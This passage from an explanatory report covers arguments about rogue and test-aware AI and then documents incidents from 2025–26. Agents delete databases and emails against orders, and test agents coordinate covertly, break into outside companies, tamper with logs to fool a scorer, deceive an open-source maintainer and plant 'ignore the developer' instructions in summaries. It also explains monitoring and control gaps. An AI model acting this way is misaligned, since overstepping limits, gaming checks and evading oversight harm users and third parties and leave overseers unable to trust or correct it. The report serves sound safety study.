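3. Developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so they could build a superintelligent system that pursued them.
4. Unless its goals reliably included human well-being, such a system could do catastrophic harm.

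Bengio agreed that a rogue AI was possible but not inevitable, and described several ways one might arise. Someone might build one on purpose. A system might also adopt a harmful subgoal that its makers never considered, such as releasing a virus to reduce the population after being told to fix climate change. Competition adds to the danger because companies and armies that give their systems more autonomy may outdo those that hold back.

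He paid particular attention to *wireheading*, in which a system takes control of its own reward. The word comes from experiments in which an animal could press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of its brain, and kept pressing until it starved. An AI that found a similar shortcut might do anything to keep receiving the reward, and its instructions to avoid harm would do little to stop it.

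Bengio compared such a system to a corporation. Society wants useful goods from companies but gives them the objective of profit within the law, which is easier to measure. A company may then pollute and pay the fine because that is cheaper than staying clean, or lobby to change the law, in effect tampering with its own objective. The comparison is partly reassuring because governments have restrained companies with environmental and competition law. But those laws took decades, and companies are made up of people who can object or resign. Bengio worried about systems that would be cleverer than any company and could act without people.

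Bengio suggested banning systems more powerful than GPT-4 that had autonomy and agency. The language models of 2023 had little of either, but programmers had already built Auto-GPT, a program that let GPT-4 set itself a series of tasks in pursuit of a goal. Bengio thought the safest AI would have no agency and would only help people understand the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea into a proposal for a "Scientist AI". One difficulty with the proposal is that other people may be able to turn a system that only answers questions into an agent, as Auto-GPT did with GPT-4.

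### Why a safety test might be useless

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues published *Regulating advanced artificial agents* in *Science* in April 2024, with Bengio and Stuart Russell among the five authors. The paper deals with *long-term planning agents*, systems that choose actions by estimating how well each will serve a goal over a long period. If such an agent's goal is to maximise its reward, and people may withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to stop those people from controlling the reward.

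Regulators would normally want to test an agent for this tendency before allowing its release. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Michael Cohen worked, points out that testers can find out whether an agent would escape human control only by giving it the chance. Giving it a real chance may cause the disaster the test was meant to prevent. If the chance is fake and the agent can tell, it has a strong reason to behave well, because by misbehaving it would lose all the reward it could earn after release.

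A simple calculation shows what is lost when an agent recognises the test. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new agent is dangerous, and that safe agents always pass. If a dangerous agent would pass only one time in five, a pass is good news:

chance that it is dangerous after a pass = (0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.02

If a dangerous agent recognises the test and always passes, the 0.2 becomes 1 and the answer is 0.1 again, so the regulator learns nothing from this test or from a hundred more of the same kind.

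Cohen and colleagues proposed that governments bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. The paper's abstract also mentions mandatory reporting. According to the press release *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024), they did not believe any existing system was dangerous enough to fall under the ban, and they found it very difficult to predict when one would be.

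Later evidence for their premise is mixed. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 misbehaved much less when it stated that it was in a test, as Cohen and colleagues would expect. In *CheatBench*, however, agents that suspected a test of their honesty cheated as often as the others. Testing present agents is still worthwhile because they fail so many tests. The argument applies to agents that can reliably recognise a test and plan for what comes after it, and an agent might gain these abilities without its testers noticing.

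The computer scientists Barak and Edelman had already questioned whether AI systems that plan for the long term would outwit humanity, since people would have the help of AI systems built for short tasks. But companies have a commercial reason to keep lengthening the tasks their agents can do, although METR's lower estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was tasks that take a skilled human about 11 hours, much shorter than a plan lasting years.

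The rule also needs a way to decide which agents are too capable. Osogami (2025), in *Position*, objected to regulations based on the amount of computing used, because an agent's abilities may come mainly from computing done during a task rather than during training. He proposed regulating the sequences of actions that agents take autonomously. Inspectors could check these more easily, since they could read in a log what an agent did and where a person approved it. But logs exist only after an agent has been built and run, and Cohen and colleagues wanted to stop the most dangerous agents from being built.

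### Putting the burden of proof on developers

The May 2024 paper in *Science* had 25 authors, among them Hinton, Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They repeated the warnings about misstated objectives and added that people might give a machine power that it would otherwise have to seize. Checking a machine's decisions costs money, so companies and armies that keep the checks may lose to rivals that drop them.

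Bengio and colleagues asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, when only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications dealt with safety. They wanted rules that would tighten automatically as systems reached certain capabilities. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, restrict their autonomy or halt work on them.

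Bengio and colleagues also wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe, instead of leaving regulators to prove them dangerous. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already submit *safety cases*, structured arguments that identify the hazards and give evidence that the risks are acceptable. The group thought this necessary because a system may behave differently in slightly different conditions, so a test can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot rule one out.

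Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield co-authored both *Science* papers, but the two are in some tension. A safety case needs evidence, and if behavioural tests of the most capable agents are worthless, that evidence has to come from understanding how the systems work inside. According to the May paper, developers do not yet have that understanding. For those agents, a strict burden of proof would therefore amount to the ban that Cohen and colleagues proposed.

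The day after the May paper appeared, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to set limits on acceptable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop a model that they could not keep within those limits. The promise, which resembled one of the paper's recommendations, was voluntary, and each company chose its own limits. California's legislature went further in August 2024 and passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Bengio, Hinton and Russell supported the bill, Ng and LeCun opposed it, and the governor vetoed it.

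### The superintelligence statement and the 2026 safety report

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done "safely and controllably". Unlike the pause proposed in 2023, the ban would have no fixed end date. The statement listed dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and loss of control to extinction. More than 134,000 people signed it, including Bengio, Hinton, Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed the earlier one-sentence statement about extinction, did not sign this one.

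No government had imposed the proposed ban on superintelligence by the summer of 2026. The ban would not have covered the agents that companies were selling, because the statement defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms all people at essentially all mental tasks.

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts help to write, took a more cautious view in February 2026. It described loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The experts judged that current systems lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. They disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. They also reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers might miss a dangerous capability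 before release.

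## AI agents that destroyed their users' data, 2025 and 2026

The February 2026 safety report considered whether AI systems could escape everyone's control, but agents were already doing damage without escaping it. Between July 2025 and April 2026, they deleted two companies' live databases, part of an Amazon cloud service and hundreds of one woman's emails. Two of the users had explicitly told the agent to change nothing.

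### Replit and the code freeze

Replit sells an agent that builds software from descriptions in plain English. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change a program. According to SaaStr's own account, he repeated the order many times, eleven of them in capital letters.

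After nine days of work, some of the agent's database queries came back empty. It responded by running commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. When Lemkin questioned it afterwards, the agent admitted that it had acted without authorisation, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had assumed that it was working on a test copy, but Replit then used a single database for testing and for an app's live data. He could impose his freeze only by instructing the agent in the conversation, because Replit had no setting to enforce one.

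The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not roll it back. This was false, and he recovered the data. SaaStr calls the claim a lie but adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have been a wrong guess. The Stack points out that Lemkin could have checked Replit's quick-start guide, which described the rollback feature.

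Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund, as NDTV reported. Within 72 hours he announced separate databases for testing and live use, easier restoration, and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly by restructuring the test database, because Replit makes the same structural changes to the live one when the user publishes the app. If the agent has removed a column, the live data in that column can be lost. Replit flags such changes and waits for the user's approval, so protecting the data depends on the user reading the warning.

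### Kiro and the engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division, let its coding agent Kiro change a system that shows customers what they are spending. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports, citing four people familiar with the incident, that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran, and that the service was down for 13 hours. The article does not mention Kiro disobeying an instruction or any loss of customer data.

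Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts. A senior employee said that in this case the engineers let the agent work "without intervention". It had the same permissions as the engineer using it, which were broader than Amazon expected, and nobody required the usual approval from a second person.

Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. The company nevertheless made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

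Employees also told the Financial Times about an earlier outage involving another of the company's AI tools. Amazon told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing service. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but this did not deny that a second event had occurred.

### OpenClaw and the missing instruction

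OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, gave it access to her email. According to her posts, reproduced by Willison (2026), she told it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". She had been doing this for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble.

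On her real inbox, the agent began deleting messages in bulk. One of its commands, labelled "Nuclear option", was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. At 6.00 p.m. Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. At 6.01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6.02 she told it to stop and do nothing, and at 6.03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". None of this worked, so she ran to the computer and shut down every process on it.

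Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports the loss of hundreds of emails. Gmail normally keeps mail in the trash for 30 days, so the director may have been able to recover them.

Yue blamed *compaction*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session reaches that limit, the harness replaces the older text with a summary, which may leave out the user's order. If the limit is 200,000 words and an average email has 200, an inbox of 50 messages uses a twentieth of the space, but the harness has to summarise after about 1,000 messages. Yue's test inbox was too small to expose the problem. David Parnas had warned in 1985 that a successful software test is weak evidence of how the software will handle even a similar case.

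Compaction may not be the whole explanation. Yue had earlier tried to delete every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's settings, but she thought she might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the messages to stop that she sent after the deletions had begun.

The release notes for a version that OpenClaw (2026) issued shortly afterwards suggest why Yue's messages did not stop the agent. That version added "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, and the exact words "do not do that" to the list of phrases that halt the agent. Yue had sent both. The notes do not mention her, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. A phrase still works only if it is the entire message, so a longer plea may not stop the agent.

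The agent afterwards apologised to Yue and reported that it had saved a "hard rule" to get explicit approval before acting. But a rule in the agent's memory is only text for the model to read. As of May 2026, OpenClaw's documentation describes a stronger safeguard, an approval prompt that the software itself imposes before running a command. This prompt is off by default, which the documentation presents as an intentional choice for users who trust their own set-up.

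### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings and customers. Its founder describes how the company lost its database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, where programmers test changes before customers see them. The agent ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway.

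This required a token, a string of characters that programs use as a password. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, without realising that it could also delete volumes. The agent then sent one command that took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups that Railway listed for it.

The agent's search for the token was an instrumental subgoal, much like the search for a password in the coding example at the start. The subgoal was modest, since the agent used the access for a single repair and did not try to keep it.

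When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it said it had broken. This reply is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. One of the rules it quoted prohibited destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule did not cover the deletion, because the agent had deleted the volume through Railway's own interface.

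On Saturday morning, people came to collect their cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. It eventually recovered everything, according to Abdelwahab's account for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but deletion commands sent by programs took effect at once. Railway has since applied the delay to those commands too.

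### Why a sentence in a prompt is not a lock

In all these products, a language model writes commands and a harness runs them. Before each command, the harness gives the model a long text containing the supplier's rules, the user's instructions and the results of earlier commands. An instruction such as "Delete nothing" is one sentence in that text. It makes the model less likely to write a command that deletes something, but the harness will still run such a command unless another check stops it. The instruction is therefore only a stated constraint, unlike a database login without permission to delete, which is enforced.

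Agents that nearly always follow an instruction will probably break it at least once if they work for long enough. Suppose they follow it in 999 tasks out of 1,000, and a company gives them 20 tasks a day. Over 100 days they do 2,000 tasks. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent.

Yue's instruction apparently dropped out of the text, but a model can also fail to follow an instruction it still has. Lemkin kept repeating his, so the model probably still had it when the empty queries, which looked like a fault to repair, had more influence on what it did. Crane cites a clearer example from December 2025. A Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands.

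That incident also shows that enforced limits can fail. Cursor has a Plan Mode that is meant to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan, and a member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in how the software enforced this restriction. Programmers can find and fix such a bug and then check that the forbidden command no longer runs, but they cannot get the same assurance by rewording an instruction.

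### Permissions, confirmations and backups

Companies can enforce a limit by withholding a permission or making the software wait for a person's approval. Backups and delayed deletion can make a mistake reversible, though they don't prevent it. The table compares what each of these measures did, or would have done, in the four cases.

| Case | Narrower permissions | Approval the agent cannot give itself | Backup or delayed deletion |
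|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Access to a test database only would have saved the live data | Lemkin could have refused the deletion | Lemkin recovered the data |
| Kiro | A role unable to delete the environment would have prevented the outage | A second engineer could have refused the plan | Might have shortened the outage |
| OpenClaw | Read-only access would have saved the emails and still allowed suggestions | Yue could have refused the first batch | Gmail's trash may have kept the emails |
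| PocketOS | A token without power over the live database would have saved it | Crane could have refused the deletion | Railway recovered everything, after a day of disruption |

Narrow permissions are the most dependable of these, because they work even when nobody is watching. They are hardest to use when deletion is part of the job, as it was for the disk-clearing softbot that Weld and Etzioni imagined in 1994. They also depend on what the supplier offers. Crane complained that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one project or environment, but conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Crane needed a token limited by type of action, because one limited to the live environment, which he might have needed for his web addresses, could presumably still have deleted the live database.

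Approval steps depend on people paying attention. Someone who has approved 200 harmless commands is unlikely to read the next one carefully, and many people switch the prompts off to save time. Asking only about actions that are hard to undo would interrupt people less often. Crane proposed requiring the person to type the volume's name or confirm by text message, so that an agent could not complete the step itself.

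Backups help even when nobody foresaw the mistake, but only if the agent cannot delete them too and the owner knows they exist. Lemkin nearly gave up on data he could recover, and Crane did not know for more than a day whether he could recover his. A backup does not help if an agent has sent a confidential email to the wrong person.

### Are these ordinary access-control mistakes?

Some people with no AI product to defend share Amazon's view that access controls were to blame. The Daily WTF, a website about bad programming, treated the PocketOS disaster as a familiar story of an all-powerful token stored in the wrong place. A careless employee or a faulty script could have done the same damage with that token. A program without AI caused Knight Capital's losses in 2012.

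This explains how the agents were able to do the damage, but not why they tried to. Nobody had asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything. Abdelwahab, whose company had good reason to blame the customer's token, wrote that the connection between what people ask for and what gets done is looser with an agent than with a human user. Companies often give engineers broad permissions because they trust them to hesitate before deleting a live system. Amazon employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions, which places the same trust in software that may not hesitate.

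Four cases cannot show how often agents make such mistakes, because people publicise disasters and not the thousands of tasks that go well. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools than without them. To test that claim, someone would have to compare how many destructive errors engineers and agents with the same permissions make per thousand changes.

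The two explanations also differ on who is to blame. At a technology conference in Barcelona in March 2026, the AI researcher Kate Crawford raised Yue's case in a debate about who is accountable for what agents do. Fortune (2026) asked what hope other people had if someone in Yue's job could not manage an agent. Yue herself called the incident a "rookie mistake", and she could have given the agent less access. User error is a less convincing explanation in Lemkin's case, because Replit gave him no way to enforce the freeze he had ordered.

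## AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026

The agents that deleted databases and emails were doing ordinary work for customers. In 2026, agents taking security tests attacked companies that had nothing to do with the tests. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model to find out how much damage it could do, and they usually switch off some of its safeguards first.

The largest incident began at OpenAI, where about 1,200 agents that the company meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

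### The test and its limits

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether an agent can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. To prove that it has broken in, the agent must retrieve a *flag*, a piece of secret text hidden in each task. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), each agent was instructed to use only one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

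OpenAI also enforced some limits. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, without direct internet access or any approved way to contact agents on other tasks. It could install software only through an internal service that fetched packages for it, but all the agents shared that service.

OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that it had switched off the filters that stop its public models from carrying out cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It also did not run its software for monitoring a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, on these tests. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

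### From a note in May to an alarm in July

The problem began during training, with tasks that were broken by accident. On 12 May an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on the shared service asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and they came to use the service as a message board. The table draws on two accounts that OpenAI published on 26 August, a technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

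| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet from training runs that should have had no access | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | An alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decided not to stop it |
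| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the break-in, closed the route and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | Staff restarted the security tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nobody noticed |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters | An alert about unusual activity started an investigation |
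| 20–21 July | | Staff linked the activity to Hugging Face, and OpenAI disclosed it |

The first sighting came nearly eight weeks before the 19 July alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response. It says the people leading the response in July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The responders fixed the weakness the agents had used, but the agents still had tasks they could not solve and soon found another.

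Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. It locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July, when, according to Willison, it still did not know which model was responsible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the day after the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

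By then the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. The attack had begun to fade before Hugging Face shut them out, because many of the leading agents' runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July. METR could not find out why those runs ended.

### An attack that could not raise the score

OpenAI's first explanation was that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had gone to Hugging Face for the answers. But METR and Redwood concluded that the agents no longer needed answers by the time of the attack, because they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task within hours of setting up the main message board.

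Some of the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. The agents spent the next few days looking for a way to fool the scorer. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones and to alter the records of their actions. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked.

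OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Any agent could have submitted its flag on the first night and received full marks, so the attack did not improve the scores.

The rule about using only one weakness did influence the agents. Many held back a flag they already had because they expected to fail if they submitted it openly, but they then tried to disguise the cheating. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7 per cent falsified small parts of them. In the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. This is only partly reassuring, because human investigators have to rely on the same kind of records.

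METR's inquiry also had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could study and could remove confidential details from their account. They had about 1,300 very long records, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They acknowledged that the model made mistakes and might have been too charitable to the agents. The claim about motives is still fairly secure, because OpenAI also found that most of the agents already had the right flag.

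Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious in exploring what it could do.

### OpenAI's four causes

OpenAI attributed the agents' behaviour to four patterns, beginning with specification gaming. Its example was its own CoastRunners boat, which ten years earlier had circled for points instead of finishing the race. The research model had learned more elaborate tricks. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and received a high reward, so the training strengthened this behaviour. OpenAI reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that this kind of probing had become more common as the run went on.

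The second cause was that agents kept trying and had no safe way to stop. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

Some of these tasks probably have no honest solution. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken through the specified weakness. If that is right, OpenAI's models had already solved some tasks by other means, because they had solved 78 per cent of the tasks at least once.

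An agent might never give up because of how it is scored. Suppose a correct flag scores 1 and anything else scores 0. On an impossible task, honest work and stopping both score 0. Cheating with a 1 per cent chance of success has an expected score of 0.01, so it is the best choice unless something penalises it.

OpenAI now plans to reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. If success earned 1 and stopping earned 0.2, cheating would be worthwhile only if it had more than a 20 per cent chance of working. But the reward for stopping would also lead an agent to abandon a task that it had a 15 per cent chance of solving honestly. OpenAI would have to set the reward high enough to discourage cheating without teaching its models to give up on hard tasks.

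Unauthorised communication was the third cause. OpenAI trains its models to share work with other agents when it gives them a tool for it, and believes they extended this habit to situations where they had no such tool. The message board let them pool discoveries that no single agent would have made. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and later a way to get private data out of the company's servers, and hundreds of others built on these findings.

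The last cause was that agents adopted goals from one another. One agent planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after writing in its reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on, although no person had approved anything.

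Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and instead gained access and collected credentials for the group, both typical instrumental subgoals. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing but might help the rest. An agent maximising only its own score would not do that. The behaviour fits better with a general habit of helping other agents, which OpenAI's training for teamwork may have encouraged.

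### Refusals and missing safeguards

One agent read about the break-in on the message board, called it "clearly unethical" and declined to join. Another proposed sending a polite email to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and was told on the board not to contact a real person without explicit consent. A few agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

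The agents that joined the attack were a small minority of those that had the opportunity. But most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board, so their absence from the attack is weak evidence of what they would have done if they had. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90 per cent joined in, and many of these had recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

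OpenAI also tested how much its usual safeguards would have helped. It built a new evaluation of how often a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. This tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions to a model) that OpenAI uses for its public products. The result suggests that stated constraints can have a large effect even though a model can still violate them, but the experiment changed the software and the instructions together, so it does not isolate the effect of the instructions.

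Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when tens of thousands of agents are running, because one successful agent could share its method with all the others.

OpenAI estimates that the present version of its monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate was made in hindsight, and OpenAI had improved the software after studying the incident. The alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the on-call staff did not act on an alert on 27 June. Under the new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

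OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

### Anthropic's false statement about the internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents, covering six of 141,006 runs. This rate of about one in 23,500 is a poor guide to how Claude behaves when it reaches a real target, because most of the runs probably never reached one.

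All three incidents happened in test environments supplied by Irregular, an outside testing company. As at OpenAI, the agent had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a flag. According to the prompt, the exercise was a simulation and Claude had no internet access. In fact, the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

OpenAI's agents had broken through an enforced limit, but Anthropic's encountered no barrier, and their prompt contained no ban on using the internet. The prompt did contain a false statement, which gave Claude a reason to treat every system it could reach as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed the systems it was allowed to attack.

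Three different models were involved, and they responded differently as evidence grew that their targets were real:

- *Claude Opus 4.7*, the oldest, looked for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. It recognised each time that the system was real and continued anyway, twice reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise.
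- *Claude Mythos 5* published a malicious program in a public software library. It wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The program was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials Claude then used.
- *An unreleased research model*, the newest, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

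Mythos 5 also pursued a long chain of instrumental subgoals. It needed an account to publish the program, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for a phone number, then tried to obtain money to pay for one. Anthropic said that going to such lengths fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

Anthropic saw no sign that any model was pursuing its own goal, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The false prompt supports this view, but Opus 4.7 is harder to excuse because it had worked out that its target was real. Having no separate goal also does little to distinguish Claude from OpenAI's agents, which were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them. By early September, Anthropic was acknowledging that alignment was also part of the problem,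 according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026).

The newest model's decision to stop is encouraging, though even that model had already broken into a company. Anthropic warned against concluding much from the three incidents, which were not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and saw different evidence.

### An open connection at the UK institute

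The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access to learn what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It also had the developers' cyber filters switched off. Its study compared two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for practising attacks, using 122 runs of seven models.

AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. The runs were not independent, so the gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is less informative than it looks. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions were part of a single connected effort.

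In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

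Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. It had not been forbidden to either, because AISI had assumed that models with alignment training did not need such an instruction. Some prompts were also faulty and led agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond their task, much like the impossible tasks at OpenAI. The faulty prompts cannot be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed for an honest solution. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

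The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Anthropic suspended its cyber tests. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They had no system for watching the agents' actions as the test ran. AISI said it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as the models improved.

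### Cases disclosed later in the year

More companies found similar incidents once they looked. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Meta disclosed one in August, in which a testing error gave a model internet access and the model exploited a weakness at another company. KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that Anthropic announced a fourth incident on 9 September, involving an early version of Claude. Anthropic's July review had missed this incident, so the July figure of six runs was too low.

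Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes a set-up much like Anthropic's. Irregular ran the test, the internet connection was open by mistake, and the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Gemini used basic methods to get in and stopped once it recognised that the companies were real.

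Irregular said that the same security problems had led to the incidents at several AI companies. One supplier's faulty set-up therefore explains how different developers' models got onto the internet at around the same time. Each model's behaviour once online is separate evidence about that model. Google seems to have drawn both lessons. Its head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said that Irregular had changed its testing process. In a statement quoted by i24NEWS's *Google says Gemini accessed external companies’ systems during cybersecurity test* (2026), she also said that the incidents showed the importance of training models to behave responsibly.

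Two days before Google's confirmation, OpenAI had disclosed six further incidents, the earliest from October 2025. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes, invented missing data and looked for credentials they had no permission to use. In one case, agents working together were told to use only local files but uploaded a workbook to a public website so that other agents could fetch it. Most of these breaches were smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, but none depended on a cybersecurity test that asked the models to break into something.

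One of the six involved compaction, the summarising of long sessions, which Summer Yue blamed when her email agent ignored her order. A model that summarises its own instructions has a chance to change them. An unreleased OpenAI model added new instructions to its summaries, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 of these summaries.

OpenAI announced a procedure for reporting future cases, under which any employee can flag one for review. It intends to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving other companies will take longer. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was doing this voluntarily because the industry had no common disclosure standards. The procedure depends on employees recognising such cases, which an OpenAI team failed to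 do when it came across the message board in May.

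## How experts and lawmakers read the 2026 failures

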